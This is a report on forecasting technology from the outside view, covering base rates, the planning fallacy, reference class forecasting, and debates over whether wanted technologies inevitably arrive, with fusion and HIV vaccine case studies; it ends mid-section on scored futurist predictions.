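# Forecasting technology from the outside view: incentives, persistent effort and physical limits

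## What it means to forecast a technology from the outside

An outside-view forecast estimates a technology's future from how similar technologies fared in the past. It leaves aside how engineers would build the technology, which parts are missing and who is working on it. An inside-view forecast starts from those details. For example, to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people across most cognitive work, a forecaster using the inside view would study learning algorithms, computer chips and the tasks at which current systems fail. A forecaster using the outside view would gather earlier ambitious technologies, count how many were completed, and note how long the work took.

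The reference class is the set of comparable past cases. The base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred within that class. If 30 of 100 comparable efforts succeeded, the base rate of success is 30%. Forecasters often disagree about which cases are comparable, and a different class can give a very different base rate.

### Kahneman and Tversky on two kinds of information

The idea comes from the psychology of judgement. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster may have. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information, or base-rate data, concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as how many copies novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information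 even when it is thin and unreliable, and neglect distributional information even when they have it.

Kahneman and Tversky's main example was the planning fallacy, their name for the way scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even though they remember missing earlier schedules. They traced it to an "internal approach", in which the planner thinks through the parts of the project. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may be large. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance, there is only about a 60% chance that none occurs, so a plan in which every step looks safe would still slip about four times in ten. In an "external approach", the planner skips the list of mishaps and asks how long such projects usually take.

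Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the inside view away. Their procedure has five steps: choose a reference class, estimate the distribution of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judge how predictable such outcomes are, and pull the estimate toward the class average accordingly. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Twice that proportion minus one gives a rough index of predictability, here 0.6, and the corrected forecast is

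4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

At zero predictability the forecast falls back to 4,000, whatever the publisher thinks of the book. Predictability also determines how wide the range of uncertainty should be. If ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the range for a single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. A correlation of 0.4, which reflects a fair amount of knowledge about the case, narrows the range by only 8%.

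The two psychologists offered all this as a suggestion, which nobody had yet evaluated systematically. They also doubted that it would work for every problem. They listed two technology forecasts, the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia, among the questions for which a forecaster has little or no distributional information. As a partial remedy, they suggested changing the quantity being compared. Development costs are hard to compare across industries, but the percentages by which projects overran their budgets are not.

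### The curriculum team

The names "inside view" and "outside view" became standard later, in work such as Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on how managers judge risk. Most people know the idea from a story in that paper, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reproduces. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to have a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams that had started from nothing, and to say how long they had needed from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could think of none that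 had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He knew of nothing that made this team better than the others, and thought it slightly below average. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

The expert had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate. Kahneman later recalled in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the man had not connected the history of other teams with the future of his own until somebody asked. The rest of the team had extrapolated from the two chapters they had already written, which were easier than the others and written when their commitment was probably at its peak. They could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed.

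The story is weak evidence because it rests on one man's recollection of a handful of teams, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the expert's figures "surely a fluke". He concludes only that a well-chosen class gives a baseline prediction, the one to make when you know nothing about a case except its category, and that you should then adjust the baseline for the details of the case.

### The planning fallacy, measured

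Experiments provide better evidence. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses, and asked when they would hand them in. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, about 64% longer, and only 29.7% finished by the date they had given as their best estimate. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even their own worst-case date. The averages slightly understate the delays because they exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

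The students' inside-view forecasts were still useful for ranking who would finish sooner. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, even though about seven in ten of the predicted dates were too early.

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested whether thinking about the past could correct this optimism. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment with a deadline one or two weeks away. Students in the control group expected to need 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. A group that first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished did little better. Only a group that also had to write how those habits might affect this assignment lost the optimism, predicting 7.0 days on average and taking 7.0. But the typical error in that group was still 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the control group, because the students now guessed too late as often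 as too early. Looking at past cases could likewise remove a bias from technology forecasts without making the typical forecast more accurate.

### Flyvbjerg's procedure for project costs

Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar then at Aalborg University in Denmark, turned the outside view into a method for forecasting public works. Drawing on a large record of past forecasts, Flyvbjerg (2006) reported in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that construction had cost more than forecast by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, and that cost forecasts had not improved over the 70 years the data covered. In his method, called reference class forecasting, the forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new project in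 that distribution.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg showed how it works for roads, using 172 completed projects. Planners who accept an even chance of going over budget add 15% to their estimate, those who want only a 20% chance add 32%, and those who want a 10% chance add 45%. The first recorded use was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had put the cost at about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for contingency and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the government's figures and arrived at £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

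Planners who claim that their project is different must show that they estimate costs better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects before they may add less than the standard amount. Flyvbjerg also thought that some low estimates were deliberate, because cities compete for scarce funds and projects that look cheap win. The correction works the same way whether promoters are deceiving themselves or others, although those who are deceiving others don't want to apply it.

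Public bodies have adopted the method more widely since then, though Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues find in their review, *Reference class forecasting*, that questions remain about its validity and limits. New technology is one of the cases where the method is hard to apply. Flyvbjerg conceded that choosing a reference class is more difficult when precedents are scarce, and that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes. McKinsey Quarterly, a management journal, makes the bolder claim that even a ground-breaking invention has a reference class.

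### One plan and many attempts

So far, this report has used the outside view to predict that projects will finish later and cost more than planned. People who forecast whole fields of technology often use it to argue that a technology many people want will come, which sounds like the opposite. The Issawiki entry *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* describes AI forecasts that draw on classes very different from road budgets, such as "ambitious STEM technology" and notable mathematical conjectures.

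The two conclusions are compatible because one is about a single team's plan and the other is about a whole field. The plan has a date and a budget, and a single mishap can upset it. But many teams make attempts over decades, and the technology still arrives if one succeeds, even if most fail.

The curriculum expert's figures show this. If his 40% is the chance that any one team gives up, and a ministry commissions three independent teams, the chance that all three give up is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. The ministry can therefore be about 94% confident of getting a curriculum. It can be almost as confident that every team will miss a deadline of 30 months, because no team the expert could recall had finished in under seven years. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For forty attempts with a 5% chance each,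 that is 87%. The same arithmetic explains why the building was late, since many small chances of a mishap added up to a large one.

Many historical cases fit both conclusions, and Buehler and colleagues open their paper with some notorious ones. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on the promise of a railway to the Pacific within ten years, but the builders took fourteen. Planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in 1963 for $7 million; a reduced version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The forecasts of date and price were wrong, but the railway and the opera house were both built. These cases are weak evidence of how often projects get finished, because abandoned ones seldom become famous.

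The calculation that many attempts will eventually lead to success assumes that the attempts are independent and that people keep trying. If the attempts all face the same obstacle, they fail together, and if a law of nature forbids the device, every attempt will fail. People may also stop trying. By the time Kahneman's former colleagues finished their textbook, the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it. Records of road and rail costs cannot show whether either condition holds for a new technology, because everyone already knew that roads and railways could be built, and governments were going to keep paying for them.

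### Whether, how fast and when

A forecast can address whether anyone will ever build a technology, how fast it will improve on a measure such as cost or speed, or when it will reach a stated level of performance. These questions are easy to confuse, but each needs its own kind of base rate. The first needs the share of efforts that succeeded, the second a rate of change, and the third a distribution of waiting times.

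The chance that a technology exists by a given year is the chance that anyone ever builds it, multiplied by the chance that they build it by that year if anyone does. By the expert's figures, a curriculum team had a 60% chance of ever finishing, almost no chance of finishing within seven years, and a 60% chance of finishing within ten. A forecaster could therefore have been right that the team would probably finish and badly wrong about the date. Much of the evidence on delays shows how late people finish, but not how likely they are to finish at all, because Flyvbjerg's road figures come from completed projects and the thesis averages come from students who handed something in.

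To predict when a technology will be good enough, a forecaster needs a target level of performance as well as a rate of improvement. Suppose a machine's performance doubles every two years and is now an eighth of what its users need. Three doublings will close the gap in six years. If users turn out to need eight times more than anyone thought, it will take twelve years, even though the forecaster had the rate right. This is a constant difficulty in forecasting AI, because people disagree about what level of performance would count as matching a human being.

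People also make the reverse mistake of concluding from missed dates alone that a technology is impossible. If enthusiasts have been promising a machine for fifty years, that is good evidence that their dates were poor. It is evidence that nobody will ever build the machine only to the extent that the attempts were serious and the obstacles that stopped them remain.

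## The claim that a possible and wanted technology gets built

People who expect an ambitious technology to arrive, without knowing how anyone will build it, usually rely on an argument with four premises:

- No law of nature forbids the technology.
- Somebody wants it or expects to gain from it.
- The people who want it keep trying and can pay for the work.
- Persistent search finds a way to build it within the time that matters.

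If all four conditions hold, the technology arrives in time. For AI, the argument is that a machine could in principle do any human work, that firms and states would profit from it, that they will keep funding research, and that the research will succeed soon enough. This is an outside-view argument because it doesn't describe how the machine would be designed.

To put a number on the argument, a forecaster estimates the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, then multiplies the estimates. Suppose she is 95% sure that physics allows a machine, 90% sure that people will want it and fund work on it for thirty years, and 50% sure that thirty years of such work will succeed. Her forecast is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 43%. Most of the doubt is about whether the work will succeed, which is the premise that the writers best known for the argument discuss least.

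### Clarke, Deutsch and Bostrom

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the argument in *Profiles of the Future*, a book of essays first published in 1962. In the 1999 edition, he wrote that anything "theoretically possible will be achieved in practice", however hard the engineering, "if it is desired greatly enough" (quoted in Arsov, 2025, *Quotes*).

Clarke drew this lesson from the history of long-range rockets. In 1945 an atomic bomb weighed five tons, and a rocket that could carry it to another continent would have had to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. The American military largely gave up on such rockets for almost five years, until lighter bombs made smaller rockets sufficient. Soviet engineers built the 200-ton rocket. By the time it worked they had lighter bombs too, but they used it to reach space first. Both governments knew the same physics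 but differed in how much they were willing to spend. Clarke picked this case because the Soviet effort succeeded, so it shows what a determined state can do but not how often such efforts succeed.

Many of Clarke's other examples are experts who wrongly declared something impossible. In 1926 a professor named A. W. Bickerton argued that nobody could shoot a projectile to the Moon, because a gram of matter needs about 15,180 calories to escape the Earth and a gram of nitroglycerine holds fewer than 1,500. But most of the fuel doesn't have to escape the Earth, because it burns low down and passes its energy to a much smaller payload. Bickerton mistook an argument against one design for an argument against all of them, which is easy to do when checking whether physics allows a technology.

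The physicist David Deutsch makes the more general claim that people can achieve any physical transformation "given the right knowledge", unless the laws of nature forbid it. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a page of notes on his 2011 book, quotes the passage. *All Problems Are Solvable*, a note that transcribes the writer Sam Harris in conversation with Deutsch, gives the reason. If people with complete knowledge still could not bring about some change, their failure would itself be a regularity of nature, and a law of nature would explain it, so the change would be one that the laws forbid.

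Even if Deutsch is right, a forecaster can't tell from his claim how long people will take to acquire the knowledge. One of his examples, in sive.rs' *The Beginning of Infinity*, is a simple fusion reactor. Physicists are confident that no law forbids one, so he concludes that building it is only a matter of knowing how, but learning how could take ten years or five hundred.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, rather than particular machines. A society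 that neglects one route to a capability may find another, or may return to the first once better instruments and understanding have made it easy. The short definition in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits the words "important" and "basic", so it also covers every trivial capability that physics allows.

Bostrom says that the conjecture is not a tautology and describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. He gives no dates, but notes that it may be easy to predict that a traveller will have arrived five hours after she sets out, even when it is very hard to say where she will be after one.

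### The Mechanize essay

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation". They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the stream but not stop it. In their view, AI that replaces workers entirely will be more useful than AI that assists them, so somebody is bound to build it, and the only choice left is whether to hurry.

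Barnett and his co-founders go well beyond Bostrom. They think humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever anyone decides. Bostrom allows that history might have had turning points at which quite different technologies could have developed, and that funding decisions change which capabilities come sooner.

Later in the essay they defend a narrower claim, that nobody can prevent a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They accept that governments have held back nuclear power, which they attribute to cheap substitutes, and they concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, although its benefits would take decades or centuries to appear. The narrower claim is easier to believe, but a forecaster can use it only if she can tell beforehand that the advantages will be quick and overwhelming.

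### Many people searching at once

A technology is more likely to arrive when several independent teams are trying, as the curriculum figures showed. Several teams often pursue the same invention because it depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, many skilled people can see the next step.

Cases of simultaneous invention support this claim. Barnett and colleagues cite Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray took almost identical telephone designs to the patent office. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), says the resulting lawsuit cost millions of dollars.

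Sociologists have collected many such cases. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 in a 1922 paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, and said that further research could extend the list considerably (quoted in Heleo). Potter reports in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961 and had noticed that scholars kept discovering multiple discovery itself independently. Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation. According to Kelly (2010), if inventions converge in this way, replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

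A list of 261 multiple discoveries shows that they happen, but it can't give a rate without the total number of discoveries. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to measure the rate, and most of the figures are small. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk per project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly all their protein models in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The rate looks far lower for patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes about who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents applied for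 over a similar period.

Clancy uses such rates to estimate the chance that somebody else would publish an idea if a researcher dropped it. If that chance is 2–3% a year for a typical idea, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is between 54% and 67%.

But the technologies in ambitious forecasts differ from the subjects of most papers and patents, which few other people were looking for. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. If many well-funded teams pursue the same technology, the yearly chance of independent discovery might be 20% instead of 2–3%, and the chance of a twenty-year wait would then be only about 1%. The evidence from simultaneous invention is therefore strongest for a technology that many teams already want and can nearly build, and much weaker for one whose prerequisites nobody has identified.

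Researchers who are isolated from each other also come to work on different topics. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' research topics grew less alike each year. After the Soviet Union opened up, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Clancy adds that it is far from clear how the long separation affected the overall quality of mathematics. These cases are evidence against a fixed order of discovery, but not against the view that both sides would eventually have made the same discoveries.

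The lists of multiple discoveries also leave out any idea that was within reach for, say, five centuries before only one person had it, and any idea within reach today that nobody has had. To measure these delays, someone has to estimate when each invention became possible. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Potter later used an AI model to make such estimates for a large set of inventions, and in the passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, he reports that the gap was "not particularly large" for most of them.

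Potter's result is the most direct evidence for the claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible. But it depends on an AI model's judgement about what each invention required, and it is hard to keep the invention's date from influencing that judgement. The result also covers only things that somebody eventually invented.

The delay before a possible technology gets built depends on when we say it became possible. Clarke, in a chapter reprinted in 2017 as *Arthur C. Clarke*, recounts that the English mathematician Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819 and received £17,000 from the government, but could not finish his machine because nobody could yet make gears precisely enough. Fast automatic computers came only with the electronics of the 1940s. The delay was more than a century if a computer became possible when Babbage understood the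 principles, but there was hardly any delay if it became possible only with electronics. A forecaster in 1830 could not have known which date to use.

### Competition against those who abstain

The other mechanism is competition, which can spread a technology even to people who would rather not have it. Suppose one of several rival states adopts a machine that makes it much richer or stronger. The others can copy the machine, or fall behind and perhaps lose their independence. Either way, most of the surviving states will have the machine, including some that never wanted it.

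The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), under the name military–economic adaptationism. He argued that economic and military competition pushes societies along a limited set of technological paths. He also argued determinists and their critics can both be right, because they look at different scales. A historian who studies one workshop or one decade will see engineers and politicians making real choices, but over centuries and across many rival states, competition weeds out the choices that weakened those who made them.

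Barnett and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, predicting that any nation that declines to adopt it will quickly fall far behind. Clarke's example of the rocket also fits, since the Soviet Union built one even though the United States held back.

Competition explains the spread of a technology better than its invention, because rivals can't copy a machine that nobody has built. But fear of a rival may lead a government to pay for research, as it did with the atomic bomb, and more money usually makes an invention arrive sooner. Clarke thought nuclear energy was inevitable once physicists had discovered fission, but that without the war it might have taken most of a century.

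The pressure can also act slowly. Keller, who accepts that technology largely determines what societies are like, extends the comparison with a stream in *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize. Water tends to run downhill, but some has been frozen in glaciers high above the sea for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much of modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. A society under weak pressure can hold out for a long time, so the forecaster needs to know how strong the competition is as well as whether it exists.

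### Replies from Drago and Kulveit

Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to help workers compete with automation, wrote the longest reply to Mechanize, *Technocalvinism* (2025). He compares the view of Mechanize's founders to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. He first objects to their evidence from isolated civilisations. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Spanish and the Aztecs had independently developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy, and they name the wheel among the inventions on which separate societies converge. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long but had no carts.

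How much this case matters depends on why Mesoamericans had no carts. Some historians think that the wheel was of little use without large draught animals. If so, Mesoamericans had little reason to want carts, and the case is weak evidence about technologies that people do want. Drago disagrees because people could have pushed wheelbarrows and the Incas had llamas. If he is right, a useful and easy technology went unused for centuries.

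His next objection is that people have changed the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidised renewable energy long before it could compete with coal, and the United States reached the Moon by spending far more than any market would have. These examples are good arguments against the idea that choices make no difference, but they also support the older claim that people can build what they want badly enough. Drago also argues that choices such as Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer (the design behind today's language models) brought general AI decades closer. If a few decisions can move a technology by decades, a forecaster can't predict its date from physics and incentives alone.

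Drago also notes that Mechanize is recruiting engineers, and that people who thought an outcome inevitable would not need to work towards it. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the founders claim that somebody will automate the economy whether or not they do, and they want to do it sooner. But they have a commercial interest in persuading engineers that automation is inevitable, which is a reason to check their examples carefully.

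Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how AI could gradually strip people of power, objects that Mechanize treats humanity's current lack of coordination as permanent. He agrees that humanity does not act much like a single agent now, but he thinks it is moving toward more deliberate control of its own course, and that a civilisation with such control could choose which technologies to develop. He expects a race between people building tools for coordination and people building AI that makes human labour worthless. His argument concerns whether people will keep trying to build a technology, and it would change a forecast only if coordination came first. He does not estimate when that coordination might arrive.

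### Eventually, at the usual pace, or by a date

People who disagree about this claim are often arguing about different versions of it, some stronger than others. One version is that a possible and wanted technology will arrive eventually, another is that it will arrive about as fast as comparable technologies did, and a third is that it will arrive by a stated year.

Almost nothing could refute the claim that a possible and wanted technology will eventually get built. If the technology does not yet exist, a believer can always answer that people need more time, that nobody wanted it enough, or that some unknown law forbids it. Clarke wrote of the cable for a space elevator, in the Time magazine essay *Nation*, that when people need something badly enough they find ways of making it. Nobody has built the cable, and his readers can conclude that nobody has needed it badly enough. The two ways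 Bostrom's conjecture could be wrong do not help much here, because no one can watch an effort that goes on forever. If research stops, the conjecture's condition is not met, so the conjecture is not refuted. Drago is right to call this kind of claim unfalsifiable. That does not make it false, but a forecaster can't cite the lack of a refutation as evidence for it.

A forecaster can avoid the circularity by measuring how much people want a technology before she knows whether it gets built, for instance by the money spent and the number of people working on it. She can then test whether such technologies arrive at the usual pace. She would list technologies that were unbuilt but seriously funded in, say, 1950 and that physics appears to allow, and record how long comparable ones had taken. Suppose the record suggests that each has a 90% chance of arriving within sixty years. Out of twenty,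 she should expect about eighteen. If only ten arrived, and the other ten did not all depend on the same missing part, the claim would fail, because a result that poor would have less than a one in 100,000 chance. The list has to include the failures, and whoever writes it must not know which technologies arrived.

A claim with a date is the easiest to check, provided that it has no exception that could excuse any failure. In a 1983 wording quoted on the Testerman Sci-Fi Site, Clarke found it almost impossible to imagine a technical feat that people could not achieve "within the next few hundred years". By the 1999 edition he had shortened this to the next hundred. Both versions contain the phrase "if it can be achieved at all", so a defender could excuse any feat not achieved by 2099 by calling it impossible. A checkable forecast needs to name the technology, the level of performance and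 the date, and give a probability that includes the chance that it is impossible.

One missed date rarely proves a forecaster wrong, but it should change how much weight their forecasts get. Suppose one forecaster gave a machine a 90% chance of existing by 2040 and another gave it 30%. If it does not exist by then, the first gave that outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 70%. The miss should shift anyone's odds between the two forecasters by a factor of seven toward the second, although both could still believe that the machine will be built eventually.

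## Choosing past technologies to compare with

A list of past efforts gives a fair base rate only if the forecaster decides what qualifies before looking at any outcomes. Otherwise, she could always find a reason to call an embarrassing case not comparable. She might include every technology on which a government or company spent at least $1 billion in today's money before anyone had made it work, provided that no known law of physics ruled it out at the time. She would then search old budgets, research plans and company reports for efforts that qualify, and check afterwards what became of each.

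Old research plans are a better source than histories of invention, because historians mostly write about things that people did invent. Survivorship bias is the error of judging from successes because nobody recorded the failures. Suppose that 100 technologies met the entry rule in 1950 and 40 of them existed by 2000, so the base rate is 40%. If historians wrote about 36 of the 40 successes but only 6 of the 60 failures, a forecaster who worked from their books would put the rate at 36 out of 42, or 86%.

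Leaving out failures also makes the waiting times look too short. If 40 of 100 technologies were built after an average of 20 years, and the other 60 were still unbuilt after 50 years, the median wait for all 100 is more than 50 years. The record should include the 60 unfinished efforts, with their waits listed as "more than 50 years".

The forecaster also has to record when serious effort began. George Cayley engraved a design for a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and the Wright brothers took up the problem in 1899 and flew in 1903. Powered flight therefore took 104 years counting from Cayley's design, or four counting from when the Wrights began. A rule such as "the first year in which 100 people worked on it full time" is arbitrary, but she can apply it to every past case. She must use the same rule for the technology she is forecasting.

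Controlled fusion and an HIV vaccine would both qualify for such a list, although a history of inventions would include neither. Both promised large rewards, attracted decades of work, and are consistent with the known laws of nature.

### Controlled fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. It powers the stars, and the first hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could set it off on Earth. A power plant would have to control the reaction. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that somebody would find a way to do this within two decades.

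Later planners made their dates depend on money. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a fusion plan with several levels of spending. At the highest level, a demonstration reactor would be running by about 1990. Lower levels would delay it to as late as 2005, and at the lowest the planners thought it might never be built. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set a goal of a demonstration plant by the turn of the century and stated that the budget would have to double within seven years. Congress then did not provide the money. Annual spending on magnetic fusion, the main approach, peaked at about $470 million in 1984 and had fallen to about $230 million by 1997, without adjusting for inflation.

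Bhabha's forecast was wrong, but the 1976 forecast went untested because nobody funded the programme it described. This excuse is more credible than most because the planners stated the cost beforehand. Still, money might not have been enough. ITER, a reactor in southern France funded by 33 countries, has cost several times its original estimate. In 2006 its builders planned to switch it on in 2016, but their current schedule has research starting in 2034 and the use of full-power fuel in 2039.

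Physicists measure progress in fusion by the ratio of the fusion energy released to the energy used to heat the fuel, and they call a ratio of one breakeven. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England reached 0.67. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California built mainly for weapons research, got 3.15 megajoules from fuel hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a ratio of about 1.5. In 2025 its ratio passed 4. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, roughly a hundred times what the fusion released. As of 2026 no plant sells fusion electricity, although several private companies hope to build one within about a decade.

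Whether fusion counts as achieved depends on the goal used for the comparison. A forecaster who said in 1955 that people could make a controlled fusion reaction release more energy than it absorbed would have been proved right 67 years later. If the goal is a working power plant, fusion is still unfinished after more than 70 years.

### An HIV vaccine

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial in humans began in 1987, only about a year later than she had hoped, but the vaccines did not work. People often misremember her statement as a promise of a finished vaccine.

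In 2003 VaxGen reported that its HIV vaccine had not protected volunteers in either of two large trials. Merck stopped a trial of a different type of vaccine in 2007, and some groups of vaccinated men caught HIV more often than those who received a placebo. The only encouraging result came in 2009 from a trial of about 16,000 people in Thailand, in which 51 people in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group became infected, a reduction of about 31%. Researchers adapted that vaccine for South Africa but stopped a trial of it there in 2020, after 129 infections in the vaccine group and 123 in the placebo group. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine then failed in two more large trials, which ended in 2021 and 2023, and no country has licensed an HIV vaccine.

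Money was less of a problem here than in fusion, because governments and charities spent well over half a billion dollars a year on the search for most of this period. The main obstacle was the virus. It mutates quickly and hides in the patient's own DNA, and patients almost never recover, so researchers had few successful immune responses for a vaccine to copy. They also had no measure of how close they were, like the fusion ratio. The Thai result seemed to put them a third of the way to an effective vaccine, but the next trial found no benefit.

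People did find another way to get much of what they wanted from an HIV vaccine. Lenacapavir is a drug injected twice a year, and in a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught HIV. An entry for "an HIV vaccine" would therefore count as a failure after 42 years, while one for "an injection that prevents HIV" would count as a success after about 40. Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, so the second wording is the right one for testing it. A forecaster can use either wording, but has to choose before knowing which one came true.

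### Forecasts that somebody wrote down first

Fusion and the HIV vaccine can't give a base rate, because this report includes them for being late. Choosing cases for that reason creates the opposite of survivorship bias by overrepresenting delays. A list made before anyone knew the outcomes is a fairer sample, and several researchers have later scored such lists.

One of the best-known lists of technology forecasts appeared in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts from industry and universities independently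 rated each one from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A rating of 3 meant that the innovation might still come. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% qualified.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates calling these innovations very likely. That statement is ambiguous, so Muehlhauser inferred their confidence from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, for which they would have accepted even bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given each of the 100 likelier innovations a probability above 83%. About half as many came true as those probabilities imply.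 Muehlhauser cautions that many of the forecasts were vague, that Kahn and Wiener disclaimed any attempt to predict, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were.

The hits and misses cluster by field. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst were two kinds of human hibernation, mining and power generation with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) draws the same contrast from Kahn and Wiener's work. Anyone who projected the pace of the 1960s forward would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines. Electronics was the only large area where they would have expected too little. George Wise's 1976 study sorted technology forecasts into 18 areas, and *Learning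 from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that the share that proved right ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area.

So 45% is a poor base rate for any particular technology. It combines fields with very different records and includes things that few people were trying to build. Nobody funded human hibernation the way governments funded fusion, and Kay points out that automated department stores were technically feasible in 1998 but unwanted. To estimate how often reward and effort lead to success, a forecaster would have to remove such items, using only what people knew in 1967, and recount. The unedited list does show how far two well-informed people, writing down everything they thought very likely, could overestimate what 33 years would bring.

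### Why scorers disagree

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about technology decades ahead. He commissioned the research firm Arb to score the predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose writers who were famous for their stories to avoid selecting people who were known only because their forecasts had been lucky.

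Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb's staff spent about eight weeks collecting 475 files, covering roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and pulling out every prediction they could find. They marked each one right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses). Most of the predictions had no date, so the scorers assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky counted only predictions about events at least 30 years away and left ambiguous ones out of his hit rates. In the last column below, ambiguous predictions count as misses.

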